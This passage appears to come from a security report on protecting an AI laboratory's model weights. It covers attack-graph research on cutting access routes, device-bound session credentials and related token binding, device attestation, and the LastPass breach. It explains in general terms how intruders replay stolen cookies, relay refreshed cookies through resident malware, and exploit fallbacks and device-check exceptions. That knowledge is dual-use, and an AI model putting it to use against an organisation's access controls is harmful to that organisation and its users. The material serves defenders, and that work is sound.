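An access review would probably recommend cutting the list, which would inconvenience 20 people and leave at least 400 with access. The last change works because it removes the arrow from the other submitters to the service account, and all their routes use that arrow. Running each job with its submitter's own permissions would have the same effect. Either way, someone will have to set up separate storage for the other submitters' checkpoints, because their training runs also have to resume after interruptions.

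Even then, 30 is correct only if the map is complete. If it omits five identity provider administrators who can add themselves to the readers' list, the true number may be 35.

### Choosing which links to cut

A real company has too many links for anyone to check by hand. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) describes a system built at Microsoft for choosing among them, and tests it on one large organisation's records from eight and a half days in March 2007. The graph had 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and about 4.5 million arrows of four kinds: logins, group memberships, administrative rights held by accounts, and administrative rights held by groups.

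The researchers picked 1,000 machines at random from those where someone had logged in. From 981 of them, an intruder could have taken over more than 1,000 others by using the accounts logged in on each machine to get into the next. The researchers also assumed, in the defender's favour, that each login happened only once and left usable credentials only for a moment. Under that assumption, an intruder starting from a typical machine could still reach more than 700 machines within a day.

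Heat-ray looks for a small set of arrows whose removal would split the graph into large separate parts. Finding the best set exactly is computationally intractable, so the program takes a sample of shortest paths and counts how many cross each arrow *e*. This count is the benefit of cutting the arrow, *b*(*e*). Only people in the organisation can judge how much disruption the cut would cause, *c*(*e*), so the program estimates it from an administrator's answers. If the administrator agrees to a cut, the program assumes that *c*(*e*) < *b*(*e*), and if the administrator refuses, that *c*(*e*) > *b*(*e*). It uses these answers to estimate the disruption from cutting similar arrows, then makes new proposals, 900 at a time.

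After one round of approved changes, the number of dangerous starting machines fell from 981 to 453 in a fresh sample of 1,000. After ten rounds, it was 41. Dunagan and colleagues attribute the first drop to removing administrative rights from a few groups with thousands of members. Over the ten rounds, the reviewers accepted 1,745 of 9,000 proposals, and the exercise took less than three hours.

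The three hours cover choosing the changes. Making them would take longer, since someone has to consult the people affected and sometimes rewrite scripts. The reviewers also judged most proposals by a few general guidelines, so the people who used the access might have objected to some of the 1,745.

Simple rules did much worse, even with a similar number of proposals to work with:

| Method | Dangerous starting machines, out of 1,000 |
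|---|---|
| No changes | 981 |
| Limit powerful accounts to logging in on one machine | 776 |
| Remove administrative rights from groups with many members and many machines | 503 |
| Both rules together | 240 |
| Ten rounds of Heat-ray | 41 |

This comparison is the best evidence in the study for using a graph at all. Both rules apply to each account or group separately and leave out the routes that pass through it. They still sound sensible, and a good administrator might well have started with them.

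Heat-ray measures how far an intruder can spread, but a laboratory also wants to protect particular destinations, above all the weight store. The textbook way to protect a single destination is a minimum cut, the smallest set of arrows whose removal closes every route to it. *Limited Query Graph Connectivity Test* (2023) explains that this isn't enough for a working network, because removing some permissions that look redundant causes serious disruption, much as deleting apparently dead code can break an old program. The paper proposes a program that suggests removals one at a time and tries to find out whether every route can be closed, with as few questions to the administrator as possible. In a later version by Ngo, the program displays a whole route and the administrator picks the arrow to remove. With enough questions, this closes every route if each one contains an arrow the company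 can do without.

Some routes don't contain such a link. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) assumes the defender can block only a fixed number of links, and looks for the ones to block that would most reduce an intruder's chance of reaching the top administrator account. Ngo also works out where to put decoys (fake targets that raise an alarm when touched) along the routes that have to stay open.

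All of this research concerns ordinary directory networks. A laboratory can use the same methods, but it may have to add its own arrows for the scheduler, notebooks and weight store.

### How the map goes out of date

A map of which accounts can reach which systems will be out of date within two months. People change jobs and keep their old permissions, or an administrator gives a large group access to a machine for a demonstration and forgets to remove it. Ngo notes that fixes computed from one snapshot become less effective as the network changes, and that logins change it fastest because each one can expose new credentials. Attack graphs are now standard in many large companies, yet he cites a 2025 figure that about 70 per cent of users in the networks surveyed still had at least one route to Tier 0.

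Service accounts are also difficult to check because their permissions can change over time. Parisel (2026), in *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, tracked the permissions of such accounts in one large organisation's part of Microsoft's Azure cloud. Some accounts kept returning to earlier sets of permissions, and the records contained lasting patterns of escalation that no single snapshot would reveal. For instance, an account that gains access to the weight store for an hour during each weekly release would look harmless on almost any day someone checked.

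Dunagan and colleagues dealt with the same problem for logins by treating the link between an account and a machine as permanent if the account had logged in to it at any point in the observation period. This exaggerates the danger on any given day, but an intruder who can wait will eventually get the same opportunity again. A laboratory could apply the rule to temporary permissions by keeping every link that existed at any time in, say, the past three months. It could also recompute R(*a*) for the weight store every night and have someone explain any increase.

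The data can be wrong as well as old. In the Heat-ray study, the collection system checked administrative rights only periodically, and a compromised machine could have misreported its own settings. The researchers took login records from the central login service because an intruder on one machine can't alter them there.

A complete map is also what an intruder would most like to find. Dunagan and colleagues studied only one organisation because the data is so sensitive, and they withheld exact counts above 1,000 machines. According to *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*, intruders used to rely on experience and luck to find routes, and BloodHound made attacks easier. The map and the accounts that collect data for it therefore need the same protection as the weights.

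## Tying a session to one device

Letting fewer people access the weights leaves fewer sessions worth stealing, but in the hypothetical laboratory, an intruder who replays the cookie of any of the 30 people with read access can still read checkpoints. With device binding, a copied cookie soon stops working on other machines.

### Proof of possession

With a bearer token, the browser sends the secret itself, so it has to be able to read the secret. Malware running under the same user account can usually read it too. *Device-Bound Session Credentials* (Birgisson and Monsen, 2023), a set of slides by two Google engineers, attributes cookie theft to the fact that a website can only store a cookie and get it back, and browsers cannot protect what they store from malware with the same privileges.

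Proof of possession uses a pair of mathematically linked keys instead. The private key, *sk*, produces signatures, and the public key, *pk*, can check them but cannot produce them. The device creates the pair at the start of the session and gives the service *pk*. When the service later wants proof:

1. It sends a random challenge, *c*.
2. The device returns a signature, *s* = Sign(*sk*, *c*).
3. The service accepts the device if Verify(*pk*, *c*, *s*) is true.

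The private key never crosses the network. An intruder who records *s* can't use it again, because the next challenge will be different.

All of this depends on where the device keeps *sk*. For example, Amazon's cloud tools sign each request with a secret key that never travels with the request, which is a form of proof of possession. But when a developer sets up Amazon's command-line tool with a long-term key, the tool stores that key in a plain text file, and a thief who copies the file can sign requests as the developer.

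Device binding works best with a security chip that creates the key, signs with it and prevents software from exporting it. Most newer Windows laptops have one, called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), and Apple's equivalent is the Secure Enclave.

### How Chrome binds a session

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) is a design from Google that adds this proof to ordinary browser sessions. Most of a website can go on checking cookies as before. Its developers change the login response and add two addresses, one for registering a key and one for refreshing the cookie. Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, Google's guide for web developers, describes the sequence:

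1. The user logs in. The service sends an ordinary cookie, valid for 30 days in Rubery's example, and a header called `Secure-Session-Registration` with the registration address.
2. Chrome has the security chip create a key pair for this session.
3. Chrome sends the public key to the registration address.
4. The service stores the public key with the session record and replaces the 30-day cookie with one that lasts 10 minutes.
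5. For those 10 minutes, Chrome sends the new cookie with each request and signs nothing.
6. When the cookie has expired, Chrome holds back the user's next request and contacts the refresh address, and the service replies with a challenge.
7. The chip signs the challenge. The service checks the signature against the stored public key and issues another 10-minute cookie, and Chrome releases the request it was holding.

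The user notices at most a short delay, but the service's engineers may also notice the challenge in step six, because it comes with status code 403, which normally means that a service has refused a request. In *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials*, Helme describes introducing DBSC at Report URI, a web security service, and warns that every healthy refresh includes this 403. A monitoring system that counts it as an error will raise constant false alarms.

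Signing every request would be safer, but the chip is slow and other programs on the laptop use it. Rubery notes that too many refreshes can exceed the chip's rate limits. DBSC therefore leaves the 10-minute cookie as a bearer token.

### Fourteen days against ten minutes

Suppose malware copies a developer's cookie, sends it to an intruder and then deletes itself. The intruder might be able to replay an ordinary cookie for 14 days, but a bound cookie for at most 10 minutes, which is shorter by a factor of about 2,000.

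The risk falls by much less, because an intruder can do a lot in the first 10 minutes. A connection of one gigabit per second can carry 75 gigabytes in that time, which is more than most code repositories contain but far less than the terabytes of a frontier model. A download that starts before the cookie expires may continue afterwards if the service checks the cookie only when a request arrives. In the worst case, the intruder creates an API key that outlasts the cookie. A company can prevent that by requiring fresh proof of identity before anyone creates a key.

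Short-lived cookies do the most damage to the resale of stolen access, because a cookie that expires in 10 minutes is useless to someone who buys it the next day. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) describes thieves bundling, trading and selling this access.

### Where it works

Google's pages differ on which version of Chrome introduced DBSC on Windows. Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows* and Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026) both give version 145, and the release notes describe a gradual rollout. Ackerman and colleagues announced public availability with version 146 on April 9, 2026. Most likely, some users got it with 145 and Google considered it ready for everyone with 146.

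Other browsers are further behind. Delitz (2025), in *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) explained*, a guide from the login company Corbado, has a table of browser support that was last checked on October 3, 2026:

| Browser | Windows | macOS | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Yes, with a TPM | Gradual rollout from version 147 | No |
| Edge | Yes, from version 147 | Probably, from version 147 | No |
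| Safari | Not available | No implementation announced | Not available |
| Firefox | No | No | No |

Microsoft (2026) lists DBSC among the new features of Edge 147 but doesn't name the supported operating systems, so Delitz's Edge entries are partly a guess based on the code that Edge shares with Chrome. According to Chrome's feature tracker (Chromestatus, 2026, *Intent to Ship*), Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had taken no position in February, but Delitz now lists its position as negative. The lack of listed Linux support may matter most to an AI laboratory, which will have to protect developers on Linux workstations another way.

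DBSC may not work on a Mac even with the right version of Chrome. In *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*, Helme could not get it to work on his own machine and found that Google had put the machine in a control group. Chrome received the registration header but had no working key service, and it stopped without an error message. The only sign of the failure on the website's side was that no registration arrived.

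The website also has to support DBSC. Google added support for its own accounts and announced on May 28, in *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), now generally available* (2026), that binding was on by default for Workspace customers and personal accounts on Windows. People who were already signed in stay unbound until they sign out and back in, according to Google's *Prevent cookie theft with session binding*.

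Okta and other identity providers took part in Chrome's trials. Okta also offers an early-access feature called Device-Bound Single Sign-On, which starts a hardware-protected session when someone signs in to an Okta-joined Windows or macOS machine. Microsoft's Entra ID has a comparable feature called token protection, but in 2025 it covered only some desktop applications and did not cover browser sessions.

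A laboratory's own dashboards and notebook servers need the two new addresses too. Its engineers can start from Report URI's published PHP code or from *DeviceBoundSessionHandler.cs*, which handles both addresses in Microsoft's web framework ASP.NET Core. They will probably have to rework some of it, because the specification, *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), is a first working draft from W3C, the main standards body for the web. W3C's architecture reviewers would have preferred a lower-level design and predict that this one will be harder to adapt later.

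#### What Google has published about its effect

Ackerman and colleagues report "a significant reduction in session theft" for protected sessions after about a year of using an early version of the protection. They don't give a number or say what they compared the protected sessions with.

The comparison matters because sessions with DBSC are on computers with a recent browser and a working security chip, whose owners may be less likely to install malware anyway. The control group on Helme's Mac suggests that Google can separate this effect from that of DBSC, at least on macOS, so it could probably publish a figure. For now, the argument for DBSC is mainly that its mechanism makes sense. A cookie is worth less to a thief if nobody can renew it remotely, but nobody outside Google can say how many thefts that prevents.

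### Command-line tools and APIs

Google lets Workspace administrators require a bound session for chosen applications, but the rule covers desktop web apps and not APIs. Developers at an AI laboratory do much of their most sensitive work outside the browser, so they need other methods to protect it.

**DPoP**, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, is an internet standard from 2023 with the number RFC 9449. A command-line tool creates a key pair and signs a short statement when it requests an access token. The login service puts a fingerprint of the public key, its SHA-256 hash, into the token. With each later request, the tool sends the token and a new signed statement containing:

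- the type of request (reading or writing, for example) and the address it is for
- the time and a unique number
- a hash of the access token

The receiving service verifies the signature, compares the key with the fingerprint in the token, and checks that the statement matches the request. A thief who copies only the token can't produce the next statement. A thief who also copies a statement can't use it to write to an address that the developer was only reading.

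DPoP has no 10-minute gap because the key signs every request. But the standard doesn't require a security chip, and if a tool saves its private key in a file beside the token, a thief can steal both at once. Malware can also sign statements with future times and send them to an attacker to use later. A service can prevent this by requiring each statement to include a recent random value that the service supplied.

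With **certificate-bound tokens**, standardised in 2020 as RFC 8705, the client presents a certificate when the connection opens and proves that it holds the matching private key. The access token contains a hash of that certificate, and the service rejects the token on any connection that uses a different certificate. This suits service accounts because a program can present a certificate without a person present.

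Tying a session to a certificate is difficult because encrypted connections often end at a load balancer in front of the service, which must then reliably pass on the certificate details. Delitz blames the same problem for the failure of Token Binding, an earlier attempt to tie browser cookies to the encrypted connection. DBSC avoids the problem by sending its proofs in ordinary web requests.

**Hardware-held SSH keys** protect the connections many developers use to reach code repositories and cluster login machines. SSH, the usual protocol for remote command lines, has long relied on proof of possession, but the private key is normally a file that malware can copy. Since 2020, OpenSSH, the most widely used version, has supported keys that stay inside a hardware security key. The file on the laptop is useless without that device, and by default the user must touch it for each new login.

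An attacker on the laptop can't open a new connection without the developer's touch, but the touch protects only the login. Once the developer has connected, malware on the laptop can send commands through the open connection. If the developer has turned on connection sharing, the malware can also start more sessions without another touch.

| Method | What it protects | When the key signs | Where the key is |
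|---|---|---|---|
| DBSC | Browser sessions | At each refresh, for example every 10 minutes | Security chip |
| DPoP | API calls | With every request | Wherever the tool stores it |
| Certificate-bound tokens | API calls, especially between programs | When a connection opens | A file or a security chip |
| Hardware-held SSH keys | Repositories and remote machines | When a connection opens, normally after a touch | A physical security key |

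#### Tools that still store plain tokens

Many everyday developer tools use none of these methods by default. They keep a reusable secret on the laptop, often in a file that any program running as the developer can read:

- npm stores its login token in a text file called `.npmrc`.
- Google Cloud's command-line tool saves a refresh token in a JSON file when a developer sets up "application default credentials", which other programs then use.
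- Hugging Face's command-line tool, which developers use to download and upload models, keeps its token in a text file in a cache folder.
- Docker, which packages software to run on servers, writes registry logins to a configuration file in an easily reversed encoding unless the developer has set up a credential store.
- GitHub's command-line tool uses the operating system's password store but falls back to a text file if it can't find one.

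These defaults change between versions, so a company should check what is on its laptops. Moving a token into the operating system's password store makes it harder to copy, but anyone who extracts it can still use it. Git users can avoid the problem by switching to an SSH key held in hardware. For tools with no such option, the company can shorten the token's lifetime or restrict its use to the company's network addresses, if the service allows it.

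### What binding does not stop

#### Malware that stays on the laptop

According to W3C's draft, DBSC won't stop an attacker on the device, who can probably still use the chip to sign. Malware can also let Chrome refresh the cookie and then send each new one to the intruder, so the 2,000-fold reduction applies only once the malware is gone.

Binding does not prevent this, but it forces the intruder to keep malware running on a machine that the company can inspect. W3C expects such malware to be easier to detect than a copied cookie used on a distant machine. That is reasonable for company laptops with good security software, but CircleCI's antivirus program missed the malware on the engineer's laptop. Device health checks can help, as can requiring a tap on a security key before the most sensitive actions.

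#### A session that starts on the attacker's machine

Binding keeps a session on one machine, but that machine may belong to the attacker. Suppose a developer enters a password and a six-digit code on a fake login page, and the attacker passes both to the real service. The attacker's browser then receives the session and registers a key held in the attacker's own security chip, so every later refresh succeeds.

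Hardware security keys and passkeys stop phishing through a fake login page because they check the website's address, and a login for the fake page doesn't work on the real one. They don't stop malware that has already altered the browser on a developer's laptop. The malware can wait for a real login, then register its own key with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), the protocol that ties a session to a device, and keep that key outside the laptop's security chip. The service can't detect this because DBSC deliberately sends no evidence about the device or its chip, so that websites can't use it to track people.

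The remedy for both attacks is to accept only keys the company already trusts. Ackerman and colleagues say Google is working on a way to bind sessions to existing keys, such as those behind a certificate on a company laptop. Until then, the company needs to check separately that it owns the device.

#### Single sign-on

Binding the identity provider's session to a device doesn't automatically protect the services behind it. Malware on a developer's laptop can open new services through SSO just as the developer can. According to W3C, malware that is on the laptop only briefly could sign in to the repository this way and register a key it created. It could then copy that key to another machine and keep the repository session going from there, even though the session counts as bound.

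W3C's solution has the repository and the identity provider use the same key. The repository's registration header identifies the identity provider's session and includes a fingerprint of that session's key, and the browser registers that key instead of creating a new one. The repository must then refuse every other key. This works only if the laptop was free of malware when the developer logged in to the identity provider. In April 2026, Google still listed the feature as under development.

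Helme found a simpler problem with SSO at Report URI, where some sessions were never bound. When a user arrived from the identity provider, Chrome treated the registration request as coming from another website and left out the session cookie. The server rejected the request, and Chrome didn't try again. Helme fixed this by offering registration on the next page the user opened. A laboratory whose staff all log in through SSO could have this fault in nearly every session, and a test with an ordinary password login would not reveal it.

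#### Falling back to the old cookie

DBSC lets people keep working when binding fails. Chrome may skip the refresh if the service is unreachable or the chip is busy, and send the long-lived cookie if the website still uses one. Browsers without DBSC ignore the registration header and keep using ordinary cookies. An intruder can therefore present a stolen long-lived cookie from a browser that never attempts a refresh, and binding offers no protection if the service accepts that cookie.

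Rubery suggests a safer arrangement for websites that want both a long-lived and a short-lived cookie, in which the long-lived cookie is only for obtaining new short-lived ones and sensitive operations require the short-lived one. For this to work, the service must still require a signature before it issues a new short-lived cookie. It must also stop accepting the original 30-day cookie after registration, because replacing the cookie in the developer's browser does not invalidate a copy that malware has already taken.

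Google's rule for Workspace goes further and blocks people on unsupported platforms from the chosen applications. It allows a grace period after each login, and administrators can first run it in a monitoring mode to see whom it would lock out. A laboratory could apply a similar rule to its identity provider and code repository, and exempt low-risk applications.

Even a strict service can lose the binding through its own mistakes. Helme describes two faults at Report URI that silently turned bound sessions back into ordinary ones:

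- The server kept the public key inside the general session record. The page that loaded right after login sometimes saved an older copy of that record over the new one, which erased the key.
- When the server couldn't read a damaged key record, it behaved as if the session had never had a key.

He fixed the first by storing the key separately and the second by treating an unreadable record as an error that blocks access.

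Being too strict also caused problems. During one refresh that took 1,235 milliseconds, Chrome sent an ordinary request after 205 milliseconds with the old cookie because it didn't have the new one yet. The server treated this as theft and logged the user out. This rarely happened on a developer's own machine, where refreshes take a few milliseconds, but it was common over real networks. Helme now accepts the previous cookie until its original expiry time. This gives a thief a few extra minutes at most, and it removes one reason for annoyed employees to demand turning the protection off.

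Report URI's logs still recorded successful registrations during the first of the two silent faults, because Chrome had registered the keys before the server erased them. To check whether binding works, a company should therefore count the requests that its repository and identity provider accepted without a valid bound cookie.

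## Checking the device before granting access

Binding keeps a session on one machine, but it doesn't establish who owns that machine or what software is running on it. Companies therefore require a laptop to pass device checks before it can access the code repository, the cluster or the weight store. The strongest check is device attestation, which uses signed, hardware-rooted evidence to show which device is connecting and what state it is in.

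### How Google came to check devices

Companies used to base access mostly on the network. Anyone in the office or on the company's virtual private network (VPN) could reach internal systems, and a firewall kept everyone else out. Ward (2014) points out in *BeyondCorp* that an intruder who gets past the firewall can reach the systems behind it relatively easily. According to *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, a website about the BeyondCorp project, Google began to redesign employee access after Operation Aurora, a sophisticated attack in 2009. Google moved its internal applications to the public internet and stopped trusting its own network.

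A later article, also titled *BeyondCorp* (2016), by Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, describes the system that replaced the firewall. An inventory service continuously tracks the state of every known device. Gateways in front of the applications then grant or deny access based on the device, its state and its user. They can also require a minimum trust tier, so an engineer with an out-of-date laptop might be able to read less sensitive material but not the source code.

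Google audited its whole device fleet before it introduced BeyondCorp (Google, 2019). It uses digital manifests and barcode scanners where possible so that people don't have to type in records, and its systems compare the hardware they detect with the hardware on record. An AI laboratory also has to build its inventory first, because it can't restrict access to model weights to company laptops without a reliable list of those laptops.

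The approach is now usually called zero trust, and companies can buy most of the parts. Microsoft and Apple both sell devices that can produce signed evidence about themselves. In one setup Apple recommends, each service applies its own rules to a device's certificate, which is similar to Google's tiers. Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), offers government bodies a model policy, *Windows 10/11 compliance policy*, which requires disk encryption and two checks on system software.

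### How a laptop proves its state

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, give names to the participants. Their document, also known as RFC 9334, is an informational publication of the Internet Engineering Task Force, not a standard. The laptop is the attester, the service that judges its evidence is the verifier, and the service the developer wants to use is the relying party. The manufacturer is usually the endorser, because it vouches for the hardware. If a developer opens the console of the weight store, the sequence is roughly this:

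1. **Root key.** The manufacturer has already put a private key in the laptop's security chip and signed a certificate for the matching public key.
2. **Measurements.** When the laptop starts, code in read-only memory computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the bootloader before running it. The bootloader does the same for the core of the operating system, the kernel.
3. **Challenge.** The verifier sends a random number, *c*.
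4. **Signed reply.** The chip signs the measurements together with *c*, using a key that the verifier can trace back to the manufacturer.
5. **Verification.** The verifier checks the signature, compares the measurements with those of approved software and issues a result.
6. **Decision.** The weight store applies its own rule to the result, which can be stricter than the rule for the company wiki.

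On a Windows laptop, the security chip (TPM) keeps the measurements in registers that software can add to but not overwrite. For each new component, the chip computes

new value = *H*(old value ‖ hash of the component)

where *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256 and ‖ means joining the two inputs. A different component, or the same components in another order, gives a different final value. A malicious bootloader can't hide itself because the chip recorded its hash before it ran, and the boot registers return to their starting value only when the laptop restarts.

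The challenge proves that the signature is recent, but the measurements may be much older. A laptop that last restarted three weeks ago will sign three-week-old measurements along with today's challenge. Even after a restart, the device's state can change as soon as it has produced its evidence, as Birkholz and colleagues point out.

The verifier's result commonly reaches a service in one of two ways. In the "passport" model, the laptop gets a result from the verifier and shows it to several services. In the "background-check" model, the laptop sends its evidence to the service, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for an answer. The passport model is faster when a developer opens twenty services a day, but some of those services will rely on an old result. Few people need to open the weight store, so a new check each time would add little overhead.

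#### Windows

Microsoft's *Zero Trust and Windows device health* describes how Windows 11 carries out these steps. The laptop sends its register values and a startup log to Microsoft's attestation service. The service recomputes the values from the log, and the results won't match if someone has removed an entry. It also checks that the signing key belongs to a genuine TPM and that certain security features are in the expected state.

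The laptop sends the resulting report to Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company devices, which compares it with the company's rules. Conditional Access, the part of Entra ID that applies access rules, then allows or blocks the login.

The evidence covers Windows itself, but a developer on a Windows laptop may do most of their work in the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux alongside Windows. According to Microsoft's *Device compliance settings for Windows in Intune*, a plug-in can check the name and version of the Linux distribution. Intune allows every distribution unless the company lists the ones it permits. On laptops that run only Linux, a company can use Intune to run its own checks on recent versions of Ubuntu and Red Hat, but Microsoft lists its health attestation as applying only to Windows. Linux developers therefore need separate arrangements, as they did with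 browser sessions.

#### macOS

On a Mac, Apple's own servers do much of the verifier's work. The company's management service sends the Mac a random freshness code, and the Mac asks Apple for an attestation. Apple returns a certificate that can contain:

- the serial number and hardware identifier
- the version of the operating system
- the freshness code
- whether System Integrity Protection, which stops even administrators from changing protected system files, is on
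- the startup security setting, and whether the Mac allows other companies' kernel extensions

The company then has to check that the certificate comes from Apple and that the freshness code matches the one it sent. This works on Macs with Apple chips running macOS 14 or later.

A company that relies on the result has to trust Apple, although Apple argued in a 2022 presentation that this means trusting only the Secure Enclave and the attestation servers, which can look up manufacturing records. During the process, the Mac can also create a private key in its Secure Enclave and receive a company certificate for it. Other services can then recognise the Mac by that certificate without repeating the whole process.

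### Three different claims about a laptop

Dashboards often reduce what a company knows about a laptop to one word, such as "compliant". That word can cover three claims, which attestation supports to very different degrees.

Attestation identifies a device's hardware, but the company has to check its own records to confirm that it owns the device. RFC 9334 gives the example of a company that may want to allow only healthy laptops it owns onto its network, rather than every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. An attacker can buy the same model a developer uses and get a genuine attestation. Apple therefore suggests that the server issuing certificates compare the attested details with the company's inventory.

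Attestation was designed to show that a device started from approved software, and it does this well. Malware that replaces the bootloader or turns off Secure Boot should change the evidence the device reports. The result still depends on what the company has approved, because a genuine but vulnerable version of the operating system also produces valid measurements. Intune can address this by requiring a minimum version.

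Attestation can't show that a laptop is currently free of malware. A poisoned package that runs with the developer's permissions doesn't have to touch the startup process, and a keylogger may not need to either. The infected laptop will still pass attestation, and its evidence will be accurate. Attestation can confirm that some protections are on, such as the one that prevents Windows from loading unsigned drivers. These protections make it harder for malware to take over the whole system, but malware can read the developer's files without doing that.

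Companies add device health checks for the third claim. Intune can require that antivirus software is on and up to date, and can block a laptop when Microsoft Defender for Endpoint rates its risk too high. The strictest setting, "Clear", allows no known threats, while the loosest, "High", allows any threat level. These ratings are more current than boot measurements, but they depend on the security software recognising the malware, which it failed to do at CircleCI.

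Intune can check disk encryption in two ways. The general check looks for encryption on the system drive. The stricter one verifies BitLocker, the Windows disk encryption, through the TPM, which makes the result harder for malware to fake. However, BitLocker's state in the stricter check "is only measured at boot time", so a laptop that has just finished encrypting its disk still fails until someone restarts it. For the same reason, if someone turned off BitLocker on a running laptop, the stricter check would probably not detect the change until the next restart.

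### LastPass and the engineer's home computer

LastPass, a password manager company, already required employees to use a company laptop for its internal network, but in August 2022 an intruder still got the keys to its customer backups through an engineer's home computer. The *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reconstructs the events.

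There were two break-ins, and the ICO doesn't rule out that different people carried them out. In the first, the intruder got in through a software developer's company MacBook, relied on the developer's own successful login, including the second factor, and copied 14 of about 200 source code repositories. One contained an encryption key for the customer backups, but the key was itself encrypted. Investigators never found out how the intruder got into the laptop, partly because the intruder had concealed evidence and partly because a scheduled system upgrade happened at the same time.

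Only four senior employees had the key to decrypt it, and they kept it in their LastPass business vaults. On August 12, the intruder got into the home computer of one of the four through a known flaw in Plex, a program for streaming films that the engineer used privately. The intruder then:

1. installed a keylogger, which recorded the engineer's master password
2. copied a "trusted device" cookie, which let them skip the second factor
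3. opened the engineer's business vault remotely
4. took the decryption key and an access key for the backups

The second step shows why device checks need hardware. LastPass's login system recognised a trusted device by a cookie, which the intruder could copy.

LastPass replaced the access keys for its backups between August 16 and 18 as part of its response to the first break-in, but it didn't know about the second. On August 20, the intruder exported the contents of the engineer's vault, which presumably included the new keys. The downloads of backup data lasted from August 19 to September 22.

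Amazon's monitoring service raised alerts on October 15 and 22 over what The Record describes as "anomalous behavior" in the intruder's use of cloud identity and access controls. The first alert went to a mailing list where all but one address belonged to a sister company, and it took 18 days to reach LastPass's security team.

The intruder got the email and IP addresses of 1,631,410 people in the UK, and encrypted vault data for 1,216,107. ICO (2025) found no evidence that anyone had decrypted customers' passwords. It first proposed fining LastPass £2,696,745, then set the fine at £1,228,283, or about 75 pence for each person affected in the UK.

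In the ICO's view, LastPass should have allowed access to the engineer's vault only from company-managed devices with approved software. It also criticised LastPass for letting employees open their private and business vaults with the same master password. LastPass's existing rule covered the network, but employees could open the vault over the internet from any computer. Only four people had the decryption key, so a stricter rule for the vaults containing it would have inconvenienced few employees.

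A managed-device rule would have blocked both the home computer and the intruder's remote login. It might not have stopped the attack, because the first break-in had already gone through a company laptop. But the intruder would have had to get into the work laptop of one of four particular people, and that laptop probably wouldn't have had an old copy of Plex on it.

### Where to do the most sensitive work

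Even a company laptop in perfect condition is risky for managing the weight store if the same person also uses it to read email and install packages. One main alternative is an administration workstation, a separate computer used only for privileged work. The other is a remote development environment, which runs the developer's tools on a company server and uses the laptop mainly as a screen and keyboard.

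| Set-up | Extra cost | Friction | What malware on the everyday laptop still gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary managed laptop | Little beyond normal management | Low | Everything the developer can open, including privileged tools |
| Administration workstation | A second computer for each administrator, and staff to maintain it | High; people have to switch machines, and can't read email on the second one | The developer's everyday access, but no administration session |
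| Remote development environment | Server capacity for each developer, and a team to run it | Moderate; it needs a good connection, and some tools feel slow | Whatever the developer can see or do in the remote environment, but fewer stored files |

These are judgements, and actual costs will vary a lot between laboratories.

#### Administration workstations

The workstation follows the tier model's rule that powerful credentials must never end up on a less trusted machine. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's framework for essential services partly reflects this rule, as it treats administration from devices the organisation doesn't manage as a sign of failure. The ICO cited this against LastPass.

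An administrator can undo the benefit by connecting to the workstation by remote desktop from an everyday laptop, because malware on that laptop can watch the screen and type commands. Running a virtual machine for administration on the laptop has the same weakness, since whoever controls the laptop can control the virtual machine. It is safer to use a locked-down computer for administration and run a virtual machine on it for email and browsing. The company also has to make the weight store's administration console reject every device except the administration workstations, or people will open it from whatever computer is on their desk.

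#### Remote development environments

A remote environment suits people who write code all day. Source code and checkpoints can stay on company servers, so someone who steals the laptop finds little on it. The company can also delete the environment each evening and build a new one from a known image, which removes any malware that infected only that copy.

A poisoned package will now usually run on the server instead of the laptop. That is an improvement only if the server holds fewer credentials than the laptop did, because the malware will find any API keys the company puts there. Malware on the laptop can still use the live connection, as it can with SSH.

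Device checks can also fail in remote environments. Microsoft's *Windows enrollment attestation* works only on physical devices, and it excludes the remote products Windows 365 Cloud PCs and Microsoft Dev Box, even if they have a virtual TPM. A laboratory that uses them has to check the user's laptop when it connects and rely on other evidence for the remote machine. If the laboratory instead exempts virtual machines from the check, an intruder who gains access to one can avoid the check too.

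In the hypothetical laboratory described earlier, the 30 people with access to checkpoints are mostly researchers, who could work in remote environments without direct downloads. The five administrators of the identity provider would need dedicated workstations. At $2,000 each, these would cost $10,000, which is negligible compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Using a separate machine would also take the administrators' time and try their patience, which is harder to budget for.

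### How device checks fail

Device checks can have **exceptions** from the first day. By default, Microsoft counts a device with no compliance policy as compliant, so a laptop that was never assigned one may pass. Microsoft advises companies that use Conditional Access to change this default. Intune normally marks a device noncompliant as soon as it detects a problem, but Microsoft's *Configure actions for noncompliant devices in Intune* describes how administrators can add a grace period. A few days may be reasonable for a missed update, but much less so for a malware alert. The people who can grant exceptions or change the rules also belong on the map of who can reach the weights.

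**Partial rollout** left both LastPass and OpenAI exposed. LastPass's rule didn't cover the vault, and two OpenAI laptops were still waiting for new package settings. Windows devices that a company enrols through one of Microsoft's own methods always fail attestation at enrolment, so an administrator has to rerun it afterwards from a report.

**Stale data** is partly a settings problem. Intune accepts a device's last compliance status for 30 days by default, and companies can set this limit anywhere from 1 to 120 days. A laptop that stopped reporting the day malware arrived could therefore still count as compliant for a month. For comparison, the LastPass downloads lasted 34 days. A laboratory could set the general limit to a few days and require a new check for access to the weight store.

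A **lost or stolen laptop** still has its private key, so it can prove that it is a company device until the company revokes the certificate and changes the inventory record. Erasing a Mac destroys its hardware-bound key, but a thief may be able to block the erase command while leaving other connections open. Apple's *Deploy Managed Device Attestation* advises companies to plan for devices that lose their authorisation, for example by shortening certificate lifetimes or having services check for revocation. Services that cache access decisions also need to expire them quickly so that these devices do not keep their access.

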